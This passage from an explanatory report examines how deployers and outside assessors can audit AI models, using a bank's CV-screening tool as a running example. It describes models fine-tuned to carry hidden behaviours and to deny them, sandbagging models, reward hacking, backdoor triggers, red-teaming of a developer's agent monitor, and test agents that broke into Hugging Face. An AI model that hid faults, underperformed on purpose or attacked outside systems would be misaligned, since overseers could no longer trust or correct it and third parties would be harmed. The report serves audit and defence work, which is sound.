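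An attribution graph might show some of the steps between the gap and the score, but the bank couldn't count on getting one. If 500 rejected applicants a year asked for a reason, an analyst would need 500 to 1,000 hours at the speed Lindsey and colleagues reported, not counting time for interventions. At their success rate, about 125 of the graphs would provide any insight. The number would probably be lower, because CVs are longer and messier than the prompts they studied.

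Suppose instead that none of the interventions changed her score. The bank could tell her that it had tested for certain influences and found no effect, but it couldn't tell her that the model had treated her fairly. The probe might have measured the wrong direction, the model might have used her sex in some other form, or the real cause might be something nobody thought of. Lindsey and colleagues similarly write that when their own method finds no problem, this should only slightly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous, because there is a significant chance that the method missed something.

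The bank also could not give the applicant a complete list of reasons with the right weight for each, because part of the computation would remain in error nodes or other unlabelled activity, and several explanations might pass the same tests. The bank would still have to decide whether two years away from work should count against someone applying to manage a branch, and defend that decision, because reading activations cannot settle the question.

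## How much access to the weights helps an auditor

The analyst who investigated the rejected applicant's score started with a suspicion supplied by the applicant. An auditor often starts without one, and must find out what is wrong with a model before asking why. To measure how much access to the weights helps with this, researchers plant a fault in a model, give auditors different tools and count how often the auditors find it.

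### The argument for white-box access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A main reason was that an auditor who can only send inputs may find a failure but can't rule one out with any finite number of good answers. Looking inside the model might provide evidence that a failure is absent. They give the example of an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the auditor would have good reason to think that the answers don't depend on it. The bank could run the same test for applicants' sex, although failing to detect it in the activations wouldn't prove that the model's outputs don't depend on it.

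Besides reading activations, an auditor with access to the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a bad output, whereas a black-box tester has to search by trial and error. Casper and colleagues add that fine-tuning on a few examples can bring back harmful abilities the developer tried to remove. If the auditor finds a fault, the weights may also help show which part of the model to repair.

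They conceded that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. Text is made of separate words, which are harder to adjust gradually than the pixels of an image. They also described white-box and outside-the-box access as necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues for black-box access as the minimum but leaves open when an auditor needs more.

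Casper and colleagues based their argument on a survey of other research, in which white-box attacks had their clearest advantage on vision models. Only a direct comparison showed how far the argument holds for auditors of language models.

### A test with 56 models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *AuditBench*. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, so that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering users, agreeing with users when they were wrong, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

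The researchers taught some models each behaviour with 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and taught others with 40,000 invented documents about a model that behaved this way. Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, in one of two ways. The milder training gave the model evasive answers to imitate. The tougher training, which used a method called KTO, also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

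The auditor was an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working on its own. It could always chat with the target model and write a system prompt for it, which is about what most commercial APIs allow. In 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if another model judged any of them correct. Each set-up was run 16 times on each target model, so every tool's overall score comes from 896 runs.

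With plain chat, the auditor found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Three of the extra tools gave it other ways to prompt the model: writing the beginning of the model's answer, having the model continue raw text outside any conversation, and having the model write the user's next message. By themselves, these tools made no real difference, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%. When a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and gave the auditor all the results, success rose to 51.6% for writing the beginning of the answer, 53.2% for user messages and 58.0% for text completion.

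Five tools used the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, the logit lens (a simpler relative of the J-lens) and two forms of steering, which adds a direction to the activations to push the model towards honesty or confession. How well they worked depended on how the target model had learned and hidden its behaviour. The table compares them with plain chat and with text completion guided by a helper model.

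| Learned the behaviour from | Learned to hide it by | White-box tools, on average | Text completion with a helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating evasive answers | 46.9%, up from 40.2% with plain chat | 86.6% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse than plain chat | 82.6% |
| Conversations | Imitating evasive answers | About the same as plain chat | A modest gain |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points worse than plain chat | Little or no gain |

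Each row covers 14 models, so the rows count equally, and over all 56 models the white-box tools made almost no difference on average. Steering towards honesty accounts for much of this. It cut the auditor's success to 22.3%, which implies that the other four tools averaged about 38% or 39%, slightly better than plain chat.

On the models in the last row, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. With 224 runs per tool, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. An auditor should probably worry more about this result than about whether black-box or white-box tools work better, because nobody knows which row's models a commercial model with a real fault would resemble.

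Access to the model's internals sometimes helped the auditor. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On the easiest version of this model, the auditor identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder had listed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the auditor asked about AI policy until the bias showed. The list was not proof of the bias, but the auditor could use it to choose what to ask about, and a bank with no particular suspicion would need that kind of lead. Other tools did better on the same model. The auditor succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 each with text completion and prefilling with a helper.

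By contrast, none of the white-box tools helped with the models that were generous to Anthropic's researchers. But when the auditor, with a helper, had the model write user messages, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training had included many of them, and the auditor then checked how it treated people from other companies. If someone had fine-tuned a CV-screening model to favour one college, the bank might get a similar clue by having the model write CVs.

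### Why good evidence may not help

Some of these tools produced relevant evidence but still didn't help the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and offer three explanations.

The auditor sometimes made little use of its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the auditor never tried it. When it could write the beginning of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would have written anyway. Having a helper write the prompts removed much of this problem.

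A tool can also distract the auditor. Steering towards honesty often made models report faults they didn't have, and the auditor spent its time investigating these. In another set-up, the auditor could read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool with a standard set of scenarios. It then questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with plain chat, and in half of those runs its questions followed up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Its overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

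Finally, the auditor has to think of the right hypothesis. One behaviour was cheating on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder's features included one for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a good clue, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. At the bank, a feature labelled "regional colleges" would mean little to an auditor who didn't already suspect a prejudice about colleges.

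All three explanations concern the auditor as much as the tools. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable auditors may need less help. A person who knows recruitment might also learn more from the same list of features.

### "Black-box" tools that few deployers have

AuditBench classes text completion, user messages and prefilling as black-box tools because they don't use the weights or activations. But these tools require control over the exact text that goes into the model, including the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Commercial chat APIs usually insert those markers themselves, and many don't let customers write the beginning of the model's answer.

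A bank with API access to a closed model is therefore closer to the auditor that succeeded 35.5% of the time than to the one that succeeded 58.0%. The bank could still have a helper model write hundreds of varied chat prompts. AuditBench had no set-up quite like that, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from variety and how much from the unusual format. The closest was Petri, but its standard scenarios were mostly about high-stakes sabotage, not the kinds of behaviour the researchers had planted.

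A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can use all of these tools without examining the model's activations. Much of the value of having the weights may therefore come from the auditor's full control over the model's input. A developer could offer selected customers the same control over a closed model without giving them the weights, though it would have to accept some risk of misuse.

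AuditBench has limits that matter to a deployer. The behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, and other research suggests that such training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. A prejudice learned in pre-training may be spread more widely and harder to find. The main results come from a single base model. All 56 models had a behaviour to find, and the auditor could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The results therefore don't show how often it would report a problem in a model that has none.

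### When some of the models are innocent

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with human auditors. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, which means scoring worse on a test than they could. Another team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and probing activations. They judged only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly classifying all three of the other models as sandbaggers. In a further 80 person-hours, they were also allowed to train the models, and they judged two of the five correctly, slightly worse than the average result from tossing coins.

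Black-box methods failed because the first team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a model that really was weaker, so their wrong answers looked like real mistakes. The probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger across many tasks. But the first team had also given models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, and these triggered the probes on models that weren't sandbagging. The auditors ended up with conflicting evidence and little basis for deciding which to trust.

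Fine-tuning worked best. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. A deployer that only wants a working tool might not mind, since it gets the better performance either way. The bank would find this method hard to copy, however, because the tests had clear right answers and CVs don't come with correct scores to train on.

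Taylor and colleagues caution that one team of auditors and ten models, including those in a trial game, are too few to estimate how often such methods work. The models also came from people trying to fool the auditors, so an accidental bias may be easier to find than a deliberate one. Black-box methods mostly worked in the trial game, where the other team made only a token effort at concealment, but the auditors still missed one sandbagging model.

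Together, the two experiments support Casper and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary chat is a poor basis for an audit. They give less support to the argument about interpretability, because the auditors gained most from controlling the prompt and retraining the model, and less from reading its activations.

### Better tools for the same access

White-box tools may still be improving quickly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) revisits the honesty steering that had misled AuditBench's auditor. With a better way of finding and applying the steering direction, the auditor found 83% to 91% of the behaviours in models that had learned them from documents, compared with 35% to 39% with the original tool. So the original tool failed largely because of how it was built. But text completion with a helper does about as well on these models,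 and the new result doesn't cover models that learned their behaviours from conversations, which are harder to audit.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make a model describe its own hidden behaviour.

1. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model, each with a behaviour they knew. One copy, for example, played down fire risks.
2. They trained a single small add-on across all the copies, so that any copy with the add-on would describe its own behaviour when asked.
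3. They attached the add-on to copies that it had never been trained on and asked the same kind of question.

An auditor with this tool succeeded in 59% of runs on AuditBench's models, against 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box one. This ranking is uncertain because Sheshadri and colleagues found an error in the training data of some of the AuditBench models. They retrained those models and repeated their experiments, and their own best tool now scores 58.0%. The two teams may have tested different versions of the models.

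These descriptions can be correct but incomplete. Shenoy and colleagues applied the add-on to a model that someone else had trained to exploit flaws in a reward system. With the add-on, the model described 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, up from 2 without it, but never mentioned the aim behind them. The UK institute's sandbaggers, also tested with the add-on, described some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that weren't sandbagging. The difference is a real signal where earlier methods had found little, but it would be weak evidence for judging a single model.

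Another problem for the bank is that the add-on learns to report what fine-tuning has changed, while the bank may be more worried about the model as the developer delivered it. When a behaviour was present in the base model before the add-on's training began, the add-on reported it in only 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when the behaviour came later. The method looks better suited to a bank that wants to check somebody else's fine-tuned version of a well-known open model.

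It may also depend on how the fine-tuning was done. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that an earlier version of the idea quickly memorised the models it trained on and was fragile on models fine-tuned with different settings. They created extra training examples by averaging the weights of pairs of models, which requires no further fine-tuning. On AuditBench models, this raised the share of answers that revealed the hidden behaviour by 4.7 percentage points.

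### Models with real secrets

All of these faults were artificial. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) likewise used models that researchers had trained to keep secrets, and found that both black-box and white-box techniques helped auditors uncover the secrets. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used open-weight models from Chinese developers to test whether such techniques work on a fault that nobody planted for an experiment.

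These models often refuse to answer questions about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, or give false answers. Occasionally they answer correctly, which suggests they have the information. The researchers wrote 90 questions and collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model. They counted how many of those facts each technique could get out of two Qwen3 models.

Fine-tuning worked best. Across ten ordinary answers per question, the smaller model gave 26% of the facts. After training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics, it gave 73%. Text completion and placing 16 accurate answers to general questions before the real question also worked well. The second method needs no special access, so a bank with an API account could try it. Even unrelated conversations helped when placed there, so the examples may work partly by making the model less likely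 to refuse.

Having the model write the user's message, one of the best tools in AuditBench, made the answers less honest than plain questions did. The researchers also found no good evidence that a sparse autoencoder helped, because most of its features reflected the words in the text. An auditor shouldn't assume that the best tool for one kind of fault will be the best for another.

One simple way to detect false answers is to show a model its own answer as if another model had written it, and ask whether it is accurate. This worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model. Activation probes nearly matched it on the smaller model and did worse on the larger one, though a probe takes less compute because the model doesn't have to write anything. The bank could similarly show the model one of its own assessments and ask whether the CV supports it. This may work less well, because a censored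 model seems to contain the right answer, while a model with a prejudice about a college may not contain a more accurate judgment.

Casademunt and colleagues got similar improvements from text completion and example answers on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. They left out every method that required the weights, because the models were too large to load. They also knew from the start which topics the models would censor, which made the test easier than finding a censored topic that nobody had thought of.

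### Comparing two models

An auditor can look for the unexpected by comparing a model's internals with another model's and examining only the differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, did this with a crosscoder, which is roughly a sparse autoencoder that learns from two models at once. Their crosscoder, trained on 100 million pairs of activations, reserved some features for each model and let the two models share the rest.

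Researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B and found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for the idea that America is exceptional. Strengthening either feature shifted the model's answers accordingly. In a second comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B that made it refuse requests for copyrighted text. This result is more interesting for an auditor who doesn't already suspect a specific problem, because the researchers hadn't known about it beforehand.

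However, most of the features that seemed to belong to only one model didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied with the crosscoder's settings and random starting point. The feature for American exceptionalism appeared in four of five training runs, and some narrower features about Chinese politics appeared in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend that auditors use the method as a first screen and follow up with other tests.

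The bank would most like to compare this month's version of its model with last month's. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that such a comparison might have caught, before release, the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. They mention that Anthropic used one to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise tests during its training. Yet in preliminary experiments with their own method, they sometimes had trouble isolating what fine-tuning had changed. Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of their retrained models against the original with one tool that compares answers and another that compares activations. They found unintended side effects, such as invented technical details about the model. For a closed model, the bank could compare answers, but only the developer could compare activations.

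### Scanning for backdoors

A bank that downloads a fine-tuned model from a little-known source may want to check it for a backdoor before using it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scanner that does this from the weights alone. It does not require running the model or knowing beforehand whether it has a backdoor. The scanner gives every token in the vocabulary a score based on patterns in the weights. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the highest-scoring token was part of the trigger phrase.

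The scanner's rule failed when the attacker adapted to it. In eight such models, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the weights, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere, so the scanner picked the wrong token. An auditor who didn't already know the trigger would have trouble telling which part of the weights identified it. The results also may not carry over to the models that banks use, because one of the two models in the main test, SmolLM2-360M, is almost 200 times smaller than the Llama model in AuditBench.

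Scanning activations for a suspicious concept can also fail. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose makers had planted a harmless trigger during pre-training: a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. Language probes still classified the activations as English through the middle and late layers, because the signal travelled along directions that the probes didn't measure. A defence that looked for French in those layers would have missed the trigger. Inspecting the training data may work better, as it did for the planted loyalty, if the bank can get the data.

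### Skills and computing power

A bank with an open-weight model has a wide choice of tools, and their demands are very different.

| Tool | Who tested it | What the bank would need |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers in the prompt | Casademunt and colleagues | An API account |
| Text completion with a helper model | Sheshadri and colleagues | Control over the raw prompt, and a second model |
| Published sparse autoencoder | Sheshadri and colleagues | An autoencoder for the same base model, and a way to filter its output |
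| Self-description add-on | Shenoy and colleagues | A ready-made add-on, or hundreds of fine-tuned copies to train one |
| Crosscoder | Jiralerspong and Bricken | Both models, and 100 million pairs of activations |
| Weight scanner | Khilar | The weights, but no need to run the model |

Even running the model can be difficult. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes of memory before it processes any CVs. Casademunt and colleagues chose their two main models partly because each fits on one reasonably sized graphics processor.

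The bank can often avoid the most expensive step, training an autoencoder, by using a published one. Sheshadri and colleagues used one that the company Goodfire had published for Llama 3.3 70B, with labels for its features. The raw output was still too long and noisy for the auditor, so the researchers used another model to remove features that concerned only grammar or formatting, and then to discard every point in the text where the remaining features had no common theme. They chose the settings by practising on 12 models whose hidden behaviours they knew.

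That skill may be harder for a bank to get than the hardware. But the AuditBench models are public, so the bank could use them to test its own staff or an outside firm. If an auditor can't find the flattery in a model that researchers trained to flatter, the bank shouldn't be much reassured when the same auditor finds nothing wrong with its CV-screening tool.

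## Auditors and technical proofs that stand in for direct access

Most banks will never use those tools on the model behind their CV screening, because its developer won't hand over the weights. But they could rely on people with better access. The developer studies its own model and sometimes lets outside assessors examine it. It might one day be able to prove that the model passed a particular test. A bank would still have to decide how far to trust the results, which is the problem Hardwig described for anyone who depends on experts.

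### Findings from inside the model

Some system cards now include interpretability results. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes an episode during training that no customer could have seen. The model worked out that the answer to a maths problem was 24 but kept writing 48, which the training process wrongly rewarded. Its reasoning was repetitive and sounded distressed. Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to examine passages like this and found active features that it associated with panic and anxiety.

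A reader can look at the printed excerpt and agree that the reasoning is muddled. But the reader has to trust Anthropic's feature labels, because checking them would require the activations and the autoencoder. A feature labelled "panic" might actually respond to capital letters and exclamation marks. The reader also can't tell how many other findings Anthropic left out.

Outsiders can check an interpretability method more easily than a developer's finding about its own model. Nanda could try the J-lens on an open-weight model, but his success there doesn't confirm any particular result about Claude. A developer could help by publishing findings that customers can test on their own inputs.

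The wrongly rewarded answer may be the more useful part for the bank, which could ask the developer whether any training tasks involved judging job applicants and who decided which judgments were right.

### What outsiders could see and publish

Outside assessors can look for things that a developer missed or would rather not publish, but they have usually had little time. miclchen collected testing times for OpenAI's models in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had an early version of GPT-4.5 for seven days and spent three weeks on GPT-5.

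Assessors have also needed permission to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. In return, METR got the model's raw written reasoning and a version of the model without the usual guardrails. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers shared their most capable internal models, then decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

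Such an assessor can publish findings that are awkward for the developer, though the bank might suspect otherwise. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and said that part did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

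This is good evidence that METR will criticise a developer it works with. The bank still couldn't repeat the review, because Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR during other work. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

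### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both safety research organisations, investigate how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

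The investigators originally had two days on site. Their first dataset contained about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually added 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search. To see what was still missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any auditor who depends on a developer for data could use a check like this.

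They had far too much to read, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 3 million, 1,300 transcripts would contain about 2.9 billion words, and three people reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than seven years to finish.

Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free API credits. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with some serious mistakes. One copy left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out. They had no access to the main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI had shut down.

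OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. It set the dates and agreed with them on seven questions, which did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators say it redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

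They also admit they worried that their work might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and they say this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting. They stand by their conclusions, and the bank has some reason to believe them because the report lists so many of its own weaknesses. But an assessor who needs to be invited back is less independent than an inspector with a legal right to enter.

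### Employee-level access

In October, METR proposed that outsiders assessing unreleased models should ideally get about the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) compares this proposal with what OpenAI later offered. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge.

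Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague in the same field. The arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

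Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can demand redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

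That last right lets an outside reader such as the bank know whether whoever wrote a blacked-out passage objected to the redaction, even though the bank can't read the passage.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length. The table lists what each assessor will do and some of the limits.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and limits |
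|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards good results | One run; a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring still awaits agreement |
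| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor training runs and fix unwanted behaviour | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how much an auditor's access can depend on the details. Its researchers get relevant code and data and the results of training runs, and they can question saved versions of a model from different points in training. But OpenAI can withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI agreed not to hide information just because it is unfavourable, and that Apollo can suggest employees to interview.

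Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, even evidence for its main conclusions, but Apollo can explain how much this weakens the published case. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer said her team had skipped a test. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined, but not what the engineer said.

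OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's part is also narrower than METR had asked for. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI offered one training run. METR can still set its own priorities within that run and study saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and the alerts that OpenAI's monitoring raised.

### Is this independent enough?

Mother Jones argues that an investigation isn't independent if the company has the final say over much of what investigators see. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but others have made similar criticisms. Mikita Balesni, who used to work at OpenAI, says he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had already promised them far more. thezvi points out that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and that none of the four projects checks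 whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

This access can be defended without claiming that it matches what employees have, because it still reveals much more than anyone could learn through an API. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors will receive some of the resources its researchers use, such as source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. thezvi, one of the critics, considers the assessors credible and their projects worthwhile, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Apollo called its project an ambitious first step.

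Security is a fair reason for some of the limits. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An outside assessor that held a developer's training code would be a more tempting target, and the developer can reasonably ask how the assessor would protect the code. Security doesn't explain why OpenAI should choose which employees an assessor may interview.

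Financial ties between assessors and developers are a separate problem. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted the API credits. Goodfire's work seems closer to consulting, since its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. thezvi also relays a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Goodfire may do the most to make the model safer, but the bank should probably give more weight to assessors whose main job is to report publicly.

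Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that big banks get whole teams of examiners and a process refined over decades. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes the arrangement and hopes other developers will copy it.

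A small team can still find a lot if the question is narrow. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. Krell's objection is stronger against a general verdict that a developer is safe. Six people may find real faults wherever they look, but the bank can't infer much about what they didn't have time to examine.

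Developers would also struggle to hire many more assessors quickly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few organisations can yet do rigorous and secure assessments. If most of them come to depend on the same few developers for access, the bank would have trouble getting a second opinion from an assessor that does not risk losing that access.

### What would reach the bank

These assessors mostly look for sabotage, deception and failures of oversight, and none of them checks whether the model scores CVs fairly. A good report from Apollo would give the bank some confidence in how the developer trains and tests its models, but not in the shortlist.

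However, the same access would suit the bank's questions quite well. An embedded assessor could search post-training data for examples involving job applicants, or compare a model's activations before and after an update. One bank may not be able to arrange this, but a group of banks and recruitment firms might if they shared the cost of the assessor and made access a condition of buying.

The bank would then have to judge how thorough an audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this easier. An audit at the first level examines particular systems for a limited time. The fourth involves continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. Buyers could name a level in a contract instead of arguing over every detail of access.

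A common scale would improve on current rules. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without defining the term. But a level describes how thoroughly the auditors examined a model and how far a reader can rely on them, not whether they examined its use in hiring, so the bank would need to read the scope of the audit as well as its level.

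California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, makes some of this information public. With each new frontier model, large developers must publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and describes how far outside evaluators took part. The report must also describe the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The Act as signed did not require an outside audit.

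The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An unfair CV score falls far below that threshold. The bank could learn from the report whether the developer had used outside evaluators, and ask for their findings. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions. The bank operates in the EU, where it would still rely mainly on the documents the AI Act entitles it to.

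### A proof that doesn't reveal the weights

Even a thorough audit may cover a different model from the one that answers the bank's requests, because the developer could have updated the model since the audit or a reseller could have replaced it. Cryptographers have developed a way to tie a test result to particular weights without revealing them.

It is called a zero-knowledge proof. Here, the developer would prove the statement "the model with this fingerprint gave these scores to these CVs".

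1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string calculated from them. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the developer can't later find different weights that match it.
2. The bank sends the test CVs, the prompt and the rule for calculating the result. It waits until the developer has published the commitment, so the developer can't adjust the model to do well on this test.
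3. The developer runs the model and writes the whole computation as a long list of equations. All of them hold if the developer ran the committed model correctly.
4. The developer turns the equations into a short proof.
5. The bank checks the proof against the commitment, the test and the claimed result. It never sees the weights or activations.

The bank can check the proof without repeating all the work because a few random checks will expose almost any error. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the developer claims that table A times table B equals table C. Someone can test this without repeating the multiplication by choosing a random list of numbers, *r*, and checking that A × (B × *r*) equals C × *r*.

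For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). The correct C has the rows (4, 2) and (10, 4). If *r* is (1, 5), then B × *r* is (2, 6), and A × (2, 6) is (14, 30). C × *r* is also (14, 30), so the claim passes. If the developer had written 5 in place of the last 4, C × *r* would be (14, 35), and the claim would fail.

The check saves little work on tables with two rows. With 4,096 rows and columns, multiplying the tables in full takes about 69 billion individual multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million. A wrong answer could pass by luck, but this almost never happens if *r* comes from a large enough range of numbers. A real proof uses cryptography to run checks of this general kind on tables that stay hidden.

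A proof can be checked quickly but takes much longer to produce. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang report that they could prove a run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, and that the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes per CV, proving a test with 3,000 CVs would take one machine about a month. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, each CV would take about 80 minutes for a model with 70 billion weights and 19 hours for one with a trillion. Newer methods may well be faster.

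The bank would also want to know that the developer uses the same model for real applicants. After receiving the answers, it could choose 50 at random and ask for a proof of each. If the developer had sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model, there would be a 99.5% chance that at least one of the 50 answers came from that model (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), and the developer couldn't prove that answer against the original commitment.

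Such proofs are harder to produce in practice than in theory. Proof systems usually need whole numbers, while models normally run on rounded decimals, so an answer the model really gave may not exactly match the one computed for the proof. The developer would also have to fix the model's random choices in advance and include any hidden instructions or filters in the proof. Otherwise the proof could be valid for the model but not for the service the bank uses.

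### Trusting a chip instead

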